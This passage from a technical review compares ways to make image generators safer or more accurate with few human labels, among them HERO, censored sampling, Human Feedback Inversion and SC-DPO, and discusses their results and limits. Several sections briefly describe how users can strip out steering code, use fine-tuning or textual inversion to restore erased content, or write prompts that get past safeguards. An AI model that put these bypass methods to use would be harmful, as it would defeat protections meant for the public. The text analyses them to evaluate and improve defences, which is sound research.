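Here $G$ is the set of good images from the last round, and $\rho$ is the share of the new batch whose starting noise is near that of the best image. Hiranaka and colleagues set $\rho=0.5$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.1$. The program picks a stored noise and adds a little new noise to it. In the second round, the result has a correlation of about 0.95 with the stored noise, whereas the correlation between two independent draws would be near zero.

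This helps because the starting noise partly determines the finished picture, even though the sampler adds more noise later. For small $\varepsilon$, the new noise has roughly the same overall magnitude as ordinary noise (proved in the appendix), so the generator's input is about the usual size. Unlike ordinary noise, which can point in any direction, HERO's noise stays close to a few directions that a person has approved.

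### Hands, roses and a cat in a box

Hiranaka and colleagues ran every experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the prompt "1 hand", the base model drew a normal hand in 11.9% of images. Their method, HERO, raised this to 34.2% with 1,152 labels, while D3PO had reached 33.3% with 5,000. Both methods left about two thirds of the hands deformed. HERO used far fewer labels, but the two success rates are only roughly comparable because the D3PO figure comes from the original paper, where different people judged which hands were normal.

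At half a second per label, labelling the hand images for HERO took one person about 11 minutes, and labelling D3PO's would have taken about 42. Saving half an hour doesn't justify a new algorithm. But if a specialist needed 30 seconds per image, the labelling would take nearly 10 hours for HERO and nearly 42 hours for D3PO.

For four other prompts, three people each trained their own model with 512 labels, in eight rounds of 64. The prompts asked for one blue rose in a vase, a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box, a narcissus reflected in water, and mountains seen from a train window. The table gives the share of successful images.

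| Method | Blue rose | Black cat | Narcissus | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Base model, longer prompt written by GPT-4 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 93.8% |
| DreamBooth, trained on four chosen images | 47.9% | 45.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| DDPO with PickScore as the reward | 71.0% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 37.5% |
| HERO | 80.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

The PickScore row matters most for domains where labels are scarce. HERO won on every prompt, even though PickScore had a huge training set and DDPO trained against it for 50 rounds instead of eight. On the mountains prompt, training against PickScore made the model worse than it had been before. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that most people prefer a landscape without a train's window frame in the way, so rewarding that preference worked against the task. A large general dataset can't supply a criterion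 that its labellers never applied, and this presumably also holds for criteria about the nucleus of a bone marrow cell.

But methods that needed less human feedback came close to HERO on two of the prompts. Rewriting the prompt needed no labels and got the mountains right 93.8% of the time. DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model on a handful of pictures, needed a person only to pick the best four images from the first batch. When Hiranaka and colleagues tried other wordings for DreamBooth's prompts, its success rate on the narcissus reached 96%. HERO's clear advantage is on the rose and the cat, where the model has to get the number, colour and position of things right. Results on those two prompts also varied more between the three people, with standard deviations of about 12 and 13 percentage points.

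The narcissus also served to test which parts of HERO do the work. Each version got 512 labels and the test used 200 images.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 40% |
| Reward of 1 for good images, 0 for bad ones | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good image, without the learned embedding | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good image, with the learned embedding | 82% |
| Full HERO: similarity to the best image, with the learned embedding | 91% |

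The learned embedding added six points and the comparison with a single best image added nine. The plain version with rewards of 1 and 0 still achieved about three quarters of full HERO's gain over the base model, so much of the gain comes from online labels, DDPO and the stored noise together. The graded reward adds information that the labeller never gave. When a labeller approves 26 images and names one favourite, the network ranks the other 25 by their resemblance to it, which works well when successful images look alike.

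That is less obvious for safety. Harmless pictures have little in common except that they lack harmful content, and the reward gives a harmless picture a low score if it looks unlike the one the labeller happened to like best.

HERO also can't teach the model to draw something it never gets right. According to the appendix, the method assumes the base model already succeeds sometimes, and makes those successes more frequent. The base model's success rates on the four prompts in the table were 35% to 42%. If a base model drew a rare type of cell correctly in 1% of images, a first batch of 64 would contain no correct cell about half the time, and the specialist would have nothing to approve.

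The figure of 512 labels covers one run on one prompt. The runs behind HERO's row in the table took 6,144 labels in total. Comparing the four versions of HERO on the narcissus took another 2,848, including the judgements of the test images. Later users can adopt the settings that worked, but for a new kind of image they may have to repeat some of the search for settings, and they will certainly have to judge a new set of test images.

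Training also made the pictures more alike. To measure variety, Hiranaka and colleagues took the CLIP embeddings of the images in a batch and subtracted their average similarity from one:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(I_i,I_j)$$

HERO's pictures scored slightly below the base model's for variety, which could fall further as the rounds went on. DreamBooth generally did worse, except on the cat and the mountains. The parameter $\rho$ also affects variety. When every image of the cat started near the noise of the single best one, success averaged 70.8% and differed widely between runs early in training, apparently because the model could settle on one mediocre solution. A small loss of variety hardly matters for a picture of a rose, but a hospital that wants synthetic cells for training students or another AI needs the full range of normal and abnormal shapes. A general measure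 like CLIP similarity may miss the loss of a subtle one.

### From one unsafe prompt to fourteen others

HERO needs a few hundred labels per prompt, and nobody can label eight rounds of 64 images for everything a user might type. It would therefore be little use for safety unless what the model learned from one prompt carried over to others.

Hiranaka and colleagues found that a trainer's preferences can carry over to a new prompt. Two people trained separate models on the mountain prompt, one preferring green scenery and the other snow. Given a prompt for a hiker looking at mountains from a hilltop, each model still produced the scenery its trainer preferred.

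The HERO researchers then tested safety by training a model on the single prompt "sexy", with a person marking images to reduce nudity. They tried it on the 14 suggestive prompts that Yang and colleagues had used for D3PO. The share of safe images rose from 57.5% for the base model to 87.0%. HERO used about 500 labels and none of the 14 prompts in training, whereas D3PO was trained on those prompts with 10,000 labels, made by one person and checked by a second. Needing fewer labels also matters for the labellers, who looked at hundreds of sexual images instead of thousands.

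A rise of almost 30 points from one prompt is impressive and is the best evidence in this work that a few labels can teach a model something general about safety. But 13% of the images, about one in eight, are still unsafe. That failure rate is too high for a children's product, and on suggestive prompts it would be poor for most public services too.

The test was also easy. The 14 prompts include "sexy pose", "seductive allure", "artful sensuality" and "intimate moments", all close in meaning to the training prompt. They are vague enough that a picture of a clothed person or a vase of flowers would be acceptable, whereas a user who wants explicit pictures asks for them in plain words. The results also don't cover gore or hate symbols, which look nothing like nudity and which the labeller never had to mark.

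The starting noise is a more serious problem. For this test, Hiranaka and colleagues generated HERO's images from noise they had stored during training, and they give no safety rate for the same model starting from ordinary noise. The 87.0% therefore reflects both the new weights and the selected noise. Noise that led to a safe picture for "sexy" may well favour a similar, safe composition for "sexy pose", even in a model without fine-tuning.

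In the cat experiment, one version drew fresh random noise for every batch, and Hiranaka and colleagues conclude that stored noise makes training more efficient. That result concerns the speed of learning, not how much of the safety is in the weights. To find that out, someone would have to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the 14 prompts, each with ordinary noise and with stored noise. Comparing the four safety rates would separate the effect of the weights from that of the noise, and the only real work would be judging the images. Adding some plainly harmless prompts would also be worthwhile, because a model that turned every request into a variation on one safe picture would score very well on the unsafe prompts.

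The answer matters because the developer doesn't always control the noise. A company that runs the model on its own servers can start every image from an approved noise and accept less variety. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can start from any noise, and only the improvement that comes from the weights remains. Users can leave out even that improvement if the correction comes as a separate file, as it does with many LoRA models.

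### Newer base models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and image generators have improved greatly since. It is still unclear whether 500 live human labels could retrain a current one, because researchers who took up parts of the idea have mostly replaced the human labeller.

*SPIE* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes models that edit images according to an instruction. Like D3PO, it trains online, on samples generated throughout training, but AI models make the judgements. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) also trains online, and starts from FLUX.1 dev, a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its scores come from HPSv2.1, a ready-made reward model trained on the large general datasets of human labels that HERO was meant to do without.

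Other projects use a small set of examples fixed in advance. *Di3PO* (2026) improved how SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, draws written text, using only 300 preference pairs. Google's image generator Imagen 3 produced the pairs from prompts written by the language model Gemini 2.5. Training ran for 900 steps with 16 pairs at a time, so the model saw each pair about 48 times. This suggests that a newer base model can learn a narrow skill from a few hundred examples. It works because a stronger generator can already draw legible text, and there is no comparable supply of examples for faults that only a specialist can see.

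"Minimal" is now also used for much larger amounts of feedback. *SAIL* (2026), whose full title includes "with Minimal Human Feedback", starts with 6% of the human preference data and extends it with the model's own judgements. For a dataset the size of Pick-a-Pic v2, 6% would be about 51,000 pairs, a hundred times as many labels as HERO used for a rose.

There is no obvious technical reason why HERO couldn't run on a newer generator. With a flow-matching model, it would need to add noise at every step, as Flow-GRPO does. A better base model would also produce more good images in the first batch, which might reduce the number of labels needed for prompts like the cat in the box.

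HERO may become less effective for safety as the model improves, because its embedding needs bad images to push away from the best one, and these become rare. At a failure rate of 1%, about half of all batches of 64 contain no bad images and so give no triplets. The labeller can still pick a favourite, and training will still move the model towards it, but the model would learn which safe images the labeller prefers and very little about unsafe ones.

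## Are fewer labels enough if they only teach the model what to avoid?

D3PO and HERO retrain a generator to make good images more often. If a model already makes good images most of the time, stopping it from making bad ones may be enough. This is easier because a small network can learn to recognise a watermark from a few examples, while drawing a correct hand takes a skill the generator may lack.

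*Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) leaves the generator unchanged and uses such a network to steer it. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) turns people's judgements into an artificial word for the harmful content, then fine-tunes the generator until that word has no effect.

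### Steering each denoising step

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model produces image $x$, and $r(x)$ the probability that a person would accept it. Censored sampling aims to draw images from the distribution

$$p_{\text{censor}}(x)\propto p(x)\,r(x)$$

Acceptable images keep almost all of their probability and unacceptable ones lose almost all of it. Suppose 11.4% of images have a fault, and $r$ is 0.05 for those and 0.9 for the rest. The failure rate then falls to

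$$\frac{0.114\times0.05}{0.114\times0.05+0.886\times0.9}\approx 0.7\%$$

To approximate this distribution, the program corrects the noise that the generator predicts at every step:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\omega\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log r_t(x_t)$$

The gradient is the change to the noisy image that would most quickly raise its estimated chance of turning out acceptable. Subtracting it from the predicted noise pushes the next, cleaner image in that direction. The formula works because the predicted noise, divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, approximates the gradient of $\log p_t$. Taking the logarithm turns the product of $p$ and $r$ into a sum, so the two gradients add. This is classifier guidance, a precursor of classifier-free guidance, with a reward model as the classifier. A weight of $\omega=1$ approximates the target distribution, and a larger weight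 makes doubtful images even rarer.

The reward model $r_t$ has to judge noisy images, so Yoon and colleagues train it on labelled images with noise added. For most of the larger pictures they instead apply an ordinary image classifier to the generator's current estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it can start from ResNet18, a classifier already trained on more than a million labelled photographs. The harder tasks depended on that earlier training. Steering away from badly drawn bedrooms with a different reward model, trained from scratch, produced 15.7% faulty images, compared with 12.6% without any steering. So the few minutes of feedback in the title depend on many earlier labels, and a network trained on everyday photographs may help less with blood cells.

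### Rare faults and common faults

If about one image in nine is bad, a labeller who needs ten bad examples ends up with some 80 good ones as well. To use this lopsided set, Yoon and colleagues train five reward models. Each gets all the bad examples and its own random sample of equally many good ones, and the final score is the product

$$r(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{5} r_k(x)$$

If all five models score an image 0.9, the product of their scores is 0.59. If one of them scores it 0.1, the product drops to 0.07, so an image effectively needs a high score from all five. In an experiment on watermarks, the five models left 1.4% of images faulty, compared with 3.8% for a single model trained on all the same labels.

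When most images are bad, the researchers label in rounds instead. Their example is the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, so 68.6% of the base model's tench pictures were bad because they contained a human face. In each round, a person labelled ten bad and ten good images, and the program trained a reward model on all the labels so far. That reward model then steered the generation of the next images, so the new labels covered faults it had missed. The failure rate fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. The same number of labels, all taken from the unsteered generator, reduced it only to 6.8%.

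Each round needs more labels once bad images are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, finding ten more takes about 1,000 labels, so Yoon and colleagues use a single round for faults that are rare to begin with. The five models make better use of the bad examples already collected, but their training data includes no examples of the faults that remain after steering.

Bad examples can also come from outside the generator. When the examples were 30 screenshots of watermarked churches from Shutterstock, a picture agency, 1.4% of images still had a watermark after steering, compared with 0.76% when they came from the generator. A hotline that is legally allowed to hold abuse images could, in principle, train a reward model this way without generating any, but it still couldn't measure how often the steered generator fails. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related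 method, the Safe Denoiser, which steers away from a stored set of unwanted images.

### What a few minutes of labelling achieved

The table gives the best result for each of the five experiments.

| Fault | Bad examples | Labelling effort | Failure rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | about 100 labels, under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
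| Human faces in pictures of tench | 30, in three rounds | at most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 100 | about 900 labels, 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Text in Stable Diffusion's photos of people | 100 | about 600 labels, at most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Every failure rate fell by a factor of at least nine, but the faults were visually simple, and the more varied ones took more labels. Ten examples were enough for crossed sevens, because the crossbar is always a short stroke through the middle. The "broken" category needed more, and it covered seven kinds of defect, including misshapen beds, bent walls and unrecognisable objects. None of the targets was harmful, and the Stable Diffusion experiment used only one prompt, "A photo of a human". These results make it plausible that a few hundred labels could suppress gore or nudity, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test this.

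The labelling times also leave out the time needed for evaluation. Each rate after steering comes from 2,500 judged images, or 5,000 for the fish. At 30 seconds an image, a specialist would need about 21 hours to check 2,500.

Another drawback is reduced variety. Requiring approval from five models makes it easier to reject an image. So does the training loss, which in most of the experiments counts a mistake on a good image only a tenth as much as a mistake on a bad one. Unusual but acceptable images are presumably the first to disappear. Yoon and colleagues checked variety only by looking at the pictures, which works for bedrooms but might miss the loss of a rare, correctly drawn type of cell.

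A developer could also use the reward model as a filter, generating images normally and discarding those with low scores. For the bedrooms, this worked nearly as well as steering. A strict threshold kept 56% of the generated images, and 2.3% of those were faulty. Steering alone left 4.6% faulty and reached 1.36% only with two additions, one of which repeats every denoising step four times, so the filter probably needs less computing. Steering has a clearer advantage when most images are bad. For the fish, using the first-round reward model, the strict filter discarded three quarters of the images and 29.8% of the rest still contained a face, compared with 17.8% for steering.

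### Learning a word for what people find harmful

Most programs that remove a concept from a generator need a word for it, such as "nudity". Kim and colleagues object that such a word doesn't match human judgement, since people may accept a nude in a famous painting but not a partly covered body in a sexual pose. Their method, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), learns a better word from labels.

For nudity, five people gave 650 judgements on 450 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 within three hours. They sorted the images into categories such as "exposed body parts" and "safe for children". The researchers reduced these categories to harmful or not harmful, then trained a small reward model to predict that label from CLIP embeddings, with a high score meaning harmful.

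Next, the program takes the 50 highest-scoring images and searches for a word embedding $v^*$ that helps the frozen generator denoise them. This search is called textual inversion. The embedding works like a new word in the prompt that means whatever those 50 images have in common.

The last stage, safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD), removes that meaning from the generator. It uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to reduce

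$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t;v^*)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)\big\|^2\right]$$

The first term is the student's noise prediction with the new word as the prompt, and the second is its prediction with no prompt. The symbol sg means that training treats the second prediction as fixed. Once the two are equal, the word no longer changes the picture. The teacher supplies the partly denoised images $x_t$ during training and becomes the finished model afterwards. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. As training removes harmful content, the teacher's images show only what is left of it, so training concentrates on that.

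Kim and colleagues tested for nudity in 5,000 images generated from prompts that combined the name of a country with the word "body". They tested for bleeding in images generated from prompts in the "shocking" category of I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They counted both with automatic classifiers.

| Model | Nudity test: unsafe images | Nudity test: exposed body parts | Bleeding test: unsafe images |
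|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.2% | 32.1% | 65.8% |
| SDD with an ordinary word | 2.8% | 0.60% | 30.8% |
| SDD with the word learned from feedback | 0.28% | 0.32% | 23.4% |

Most of the improvement came without any human labels. SDD with the word "nudity" already removed 96% of the unsafe images. As a control, Kim and colleagues learned the new word from randomly chosen generated images and ignored the human judgements. That left about 2.0% of the 5,000 images unsafe, or roughly 100, compared with 14 for the full method. The gain from the human judgements is real, but it depends on the measure. When they used the learned word in eight other versions of removal methods, the share of images with exposed body parts rose in six.

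The labels helped more with artistic style, which no ordinary word describes precisely. Removing "Vincent van Gogh" by name also removed some of the model's general ability to produce paintings, and 25.5% of the requested paintings came out looking like photographs. When the word to remove was instead learned from 40 rankings of five images each, that share fell to 5.1%, and the share still recognisable as van Gogh's style fell from 20.6% to 9.5%.

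The labellers often disagreed, which limits how clear a word learned from their judgements can be. Even with written guidelines, their agreement on nudity was only κ = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Harder prompts and newer generators

Independent tests partly support the SDD results. In a comparison on I2P prompts, *Set You Straight* (2025) reports 41 detections of exposed body parts for SDD with an ordinary word, against 182 for a competing method, UCE. The results are worse for prompts that attackers designed to get past safeguards. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested four sets of these prompts in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. With SDD, 4.2% to 24.5% of the images were fully unsafe, depending on the set, compared with 33.1% to 74.2% for the base model. They also used an ordinary word, so it is still unclear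 how much human labels would help against such prompts.

Kil and colleagues also found that the usual classifiers can count a ruined picture as safe. One removal method left no fully unsafe images on one set of prompts, but 45.6% of its pictures showed nothing relevant to the prompt. They therefore had a vision-language model sort the images into four classes, including one for irrelevant pictures, and its labels matched people's 82.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that image quality barely changed on ordinary captions, but that doesn't rule out ruined pictures on the nudity prompts.

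Kil and colleagues propose a method that steers sampling with a small, editable set of examples pairing unsafe terms and images with safe alternatives, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". On Stable Diffusion 3, a generator from 2024, the method raised the share of acceptable images on difficult I2P prompts from 41% to 65%. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but about a third of the images still failed.

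Faster generators create a separate problem for steering. It relies on many small corrections, and some recent models make a picture in four or eight steps. Each correction is then either too weak to prevent the harmful image or so strong that it damages the picture. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, address this for flow-matching models by changing the direction $v$ that the network predicts:

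$$\Delta v=\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)},\qquad \hat x_0=x_t-t\,v$$

Here $g$ is the estimated probability that the finished image is unsafe. If $r=1-g$, the correction becomes $-\frac{t}{1-t}\nabla\log r(\hat x_0)$, which is the same gradient as in censored sampling. The correction is strongest in the early, noisy steps and vanishes when the image already looks safe. On a four-step model, 7.5% of the prompts in one attack set and 15.2% in another still produced nudity.

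This is good evidence that steering can work on newer kinds of generator. It is little evidence about how many labels are needed, because $g$ was a ready-made nudity detector. A developer could replace it with a reward model trained on a few hundred labels, but the gradient would then be only as reliable as that small model.

### When other people hold the weights

Steering is part of the code that runs the generator, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, usually by deleting a few lines. Like HERO's stored noise, it therefore protects only a model that the developer runs.

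HFI changes the weights, so undoing it takes more work, but users can still weaken such changes. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) reports that in one test of a different removal method, the rate of nudity rose from 44% to 50% after further fine-tuning with DreamBooth. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how attackers can also use textual inversion to find a new embedding that brings back the removed content. HFI removes the meaning of one learned word, so other embeddings may still lead to the same images.

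### Faults that only a specialist can see

*Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) tried censored sampling in engineering. The researchers used TopoDiff, a generator that lays out the material in a mechanical part, given the loads and support points. TopoDiff already had automatic checks, but engineers could see faults that the checks missed, such as a part that didn't connect to its support. The researchers trained one reward model for bad connections and another for loose pieces of material, often with fewer than 100 labels.

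On 100 new design problems, the share of drawings with bad connections fell from 48.3% to 31.3% after the first round of labels. A second round brought it to 28.7%, but this further drop was smaller than the reported variation. Loose pieces became slightly more common after the first round, appearing in 7.3% of drawings, then fell to 4.7% after the second.

That is a modest improvement compared with the fifteenfold reduction for watermarks and the ninefold reduction for bedrooms, probably because a watermark looks much the same in every picture, while a beam that is correct in one design is wrong in another where the supports are elsewhere. The reward model has to learn how the drawing relates to the design problem, and a few dozen examples may not cover enough cases. Medical images have the same problem, because a nucleus that is normal in one type of cell is a mistake in another.

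Suppression, like HERO, can't supply knowledge that the generator lacks. Kim and colleagues say that HFI aligns a model's existing knowledge with human judgement and doesn't teach it new concepts. Suppose a base model draws a rare type of cell correctly in 1% of images, and a reward model scores correct cells 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.05. Censored sampling would raise the share of correct cells only to about 15%. If the model never draws the cell correctly, $p(x)$ is zero for every correct image, and multiplying by $r(x)$ leaves it at zero.

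## Can the model itself, or another AI, supply the missing labels?

Even the methods that need only a few minutes of labelling require a person to look at bad images. An AI judge would spare people that task and could score thousands of images overnight, but the faults it can recognise depend on where its definition of "safe" comes from.

### A generator that ranks its own images

Diffusion-DPO makes a generator better at denoising the kind of image people preferred. If the tuned generator denoises a new image much better than the reference copy does, the image probably resembles the ones people liked. *SAIL* uses this as a score:

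$$r(x,c)\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2\Big)$$

This score is the difference in denoising error from the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the sign reversed so that a smaller error gives a higher score. The program averages it over ten random choices of step and noise, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn two images' scores into a preference. Suppose $\beta$ is 5,000, and the tuned copy's squared error is lower than the reference's by 0.0010 for image A and by 0.0004 for image B. The scores are then 2.5 and 1.0, which gives an 82% probability that A is preferred, so the program labels A "better".

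Training starts with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on a seed of 50,000 human pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. In each later round, the model generates eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts, ranks them, and keeps the best and worst as a pair. Training then continues on a mix of these pairs and human pairs from the seed. Over three rounds, Stable Diffusion 1.5 labelled about 50,000 pairs that no person had judged.

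| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Human pairs | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 26.21 | 20.62 |
| After the seed only | 50,000 | 26.38 | 20.80 |
| SAIL after three rounds | 50,000 | 26.75 | 21.00 |
| Diffusion-DPO | about 850,000 | 26.57 | 21.07 |

SAIL beat Diffusion-DPO on HPSv2 but scored slightly lower on PickScore. More than half of its gain on each score came after the seed stage, although the model received no new information about what people like. One likely reason is that the new pairs show the current model's faults, which is also the advantage of online feedback. However, both scores come from reward models, not from people.

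The loop still depended on the human pairs. When the researchers left them out of the second round, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 instead of rising to 20.95. Images generated from different starting noise began to look alike, and the model's rankings became less accurate even as its confidence in them grew. On another set of prompts, a fourth round did not raise PickScore any further.

These experiments measured general taste, and labels that reflect general taste are a poor starting point for teaching safety. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report how often various judges pick the safer of two images. Excluding ties, PickScore, which was trained on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, picked the safer image 42.2% of the time, and a version of HPSv2 did so 41.3% of the time. Both did worse than the 50% expected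 from guessing, presumably because they reward images that match the prompt, and the harmful image often matches a harmful prompt better. Repeated self-labelling that starts from such preferences could make a generator less safe.

A developer would therefore have to start from a seed of safety labels, and the score could detect only the kinds of harm the seed covers. If no pair in the seed involves gore, the difference between the two copies' errors on a gory image has little to do with gore. It is also unclear whether a seed of 500 pairs would be enough to start the loop.

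### Eight phrases instead of labels

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, use no safety labels at all. They write five phrases for safe pictures, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three for pornography. HPSv2, which is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, turns each phrase into an embedding. The program averages the embeddings in each group and takes the difference, scaled to length one:

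$$v=\frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}}-\bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

This vector points from unsafe text towards safe text. For a prompt with embedding $z_c$, the program computes $z_c\cdot v$. If the result is negative, it treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts it:

$$z'_c=\frac{z_c+\alpha v}{\|z_c+\alpha v\|},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The reward for an image with embedding $z_x$ is $z_x\cdot z'_c$ if the prompt is unsafe and $z_x\cdot z_c$ otherwise. The shift affects only the reward, because the generator still receives the original prompt. GRPO trains the generator with 16 images per prompt. The training set had about 1,900 requests for nudity, written by the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about objects, colours and positions.

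GRPO compares images only with others made from the same prompt, so dividing by the length of $z_c+\alpha v$ makes no difference to the training. For an unsafe prompt, what counts is

$$z_x\cdot z_c+0.5\,z_x\cdot v$$

The first term rewards the image for matching the unsafe prompt. The second is proportional to the image's average similarity to the safe phrases minus its average similarity to the unsafe ones, and it has to outweigh the first. The first term matters because when Kumar and colleagues simply penalised any resemblance to the unsafe prompts, nudity almost vanished, but the pictures lost their structure and colour.

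They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. The table gives the share of images that an automatic classifier called Q16 marked as inappropriate.

| Category | Base model | With all eight phrases | Without the safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
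| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |
| Overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |

A second program, NudeNet, counted exposed body parts. Detections fell from 646 in the base model to 31 with all eight phrases and to 15 without the safe ones. The paper's headline figures, 18.07% and 15, come from two different models, though the difference between them is small for nudity. Only four of the 31 detections in the model with all eight phrases were breasts, genitals or buttocks, compared with 304 in the base model. The other 27 were feet, bellies and armpits.

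All the unsafe training prompts were about nudity, yet the other six categories improved too. The safe phrases seem to account for much of this, because without them the gains were smaller and two categories got slightly worse. But the phrases are hard to choose. With a more varied set written by ChatGPT, the model scored only 10.8% on GenEval, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 47.8% for the main version. A developer would have to inspect the results to know whether a set of phrases works.

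### What the embedding score responds to

Engineers also use scores like the second term of this reward to make self-driving systems safer. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested one such score in a racing simulator in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*. They took the camera image's average CLIP similarity to four captions about safe driving and subtracted its average similarity to four captions about danger. The score began to fall about 20 steps before the car hit something, as you would expect from a hazard detector.

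But the score fell most when the nearest hazard was far away (1.37 standard deviations) and little or not at all when it was near (0.34). Negating the four safe captions hardly changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how closely the picture resembles the scene all eight captions describe, a racing car on a track. A car drifting off course no longer fits that scene, even if no obstacle is in view.

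The result for negated captions agrees with other work. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that these models often do no better than chance on descriptions of what an image lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) attributes this partly to training data, in which at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation.

One of Kumar and colleagues' safe phrases is "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". Its embedding may lie close to those of nudity, gore and weapons, so the words "no gore" probably did not make the model less violent. More likely, the safe phrases together make every picture look more like a wholesome photograph. That would explain why unrelated categories improved. It would also fit FID on ordinary captions worsening from 37.35 to 52.28, though Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse score to training on generated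 images.

The evidence that the method works is still good for nudity. NudeNet detects body parts in the image without relying on a CLIP score, and it found almost no explicit ones. Tetteh and Fleming also found that a larger version of CLIP separated safe from dangerous captions better, and HPSv2 uses an even larger version. The evidence for the other six categories is weaker because Q16 also uses CLIP embeddings and may make the same mistakes as the reward.

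### Pairs that AI models make and label

Di3PO got useful pairs from a stronger image generator. *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for safety. Its method, SC-DPO, uses the SCP-10K dataset, which contains 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 pairs of harmless pictures from Pick-a-Pic.

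A harmful pair starts with a list of words such as "bloody" and "heroin", which GPT-4 uses to pick prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user-written prompts. SDXL generates a picture from each prompt. GPT-4 then rewrites the prompt with a mild substitute for the harmful part, and SDXL edits the harmful picture to fit the new text. Because the second picture is an edit of the first, the two have much the same composition and differ mainly in the harmful content. Two unrelated pictures would also differ in background, colour and pose, and the model being trained might learn to avoid those instead.

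A separate network, the cost model, measures harm. To train it, Ruan and colleagues generated images from 15,000 harmful prompts and combined them, together with clean images, into 80,000 pairs. GPT-4o marked each image as harmful or harmless and decided which of the two was worse. The network learned to give harmful images a positive cost, harmless ones a negative cost, and the worse image in a pair the higher cost. A penalty keeps the costs of harmless images close together, so that tiny differences in supposed harm don't override people's taste. An image's total score is

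$$R_\lambda(x,c)=R(x,c)-\lambda\,C(x)$$

where $R$ is PickScore and $C$ is the cost. The image with the higher total becomes the winner of its pair, and Diffusion-DPO trains on the result.

Suppose a harmful picture has a PickScore of 21.0 and a cost of 5, and its safe version has 20.4 and −5. With $\lambda=0.05$, the totals are 20.75 and 20.65, so the harmful picture scores higher. With $\lambda=0.15$, the value Ruan and colleagues chose, the totals are 20.25 and 21.15, so the safe one scores higher. In their comparison of settings, raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced the share of inappropriate images from 26.0% to 22.1%. Raising it to 0.25 reduced the share only to 21.5%, and the pictures matched ordinary captions less well.

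On I2P's sexual prompts, SC-DPO lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of inappropriate images from 31.9% to 4.4%. Some of the cost model's training prompts also came from I2P, which may have made this test easier. On another collection of sexual prompts, the share fell from 57.1% to 13.7%. RECE, a much simpler method that edits the weights directly and needs no preference pairs, did about as well (4.7% and 13.7%). SC-DPO's advantage is clearer on harmless prompts, where reward models scored its images higher than RECE's.

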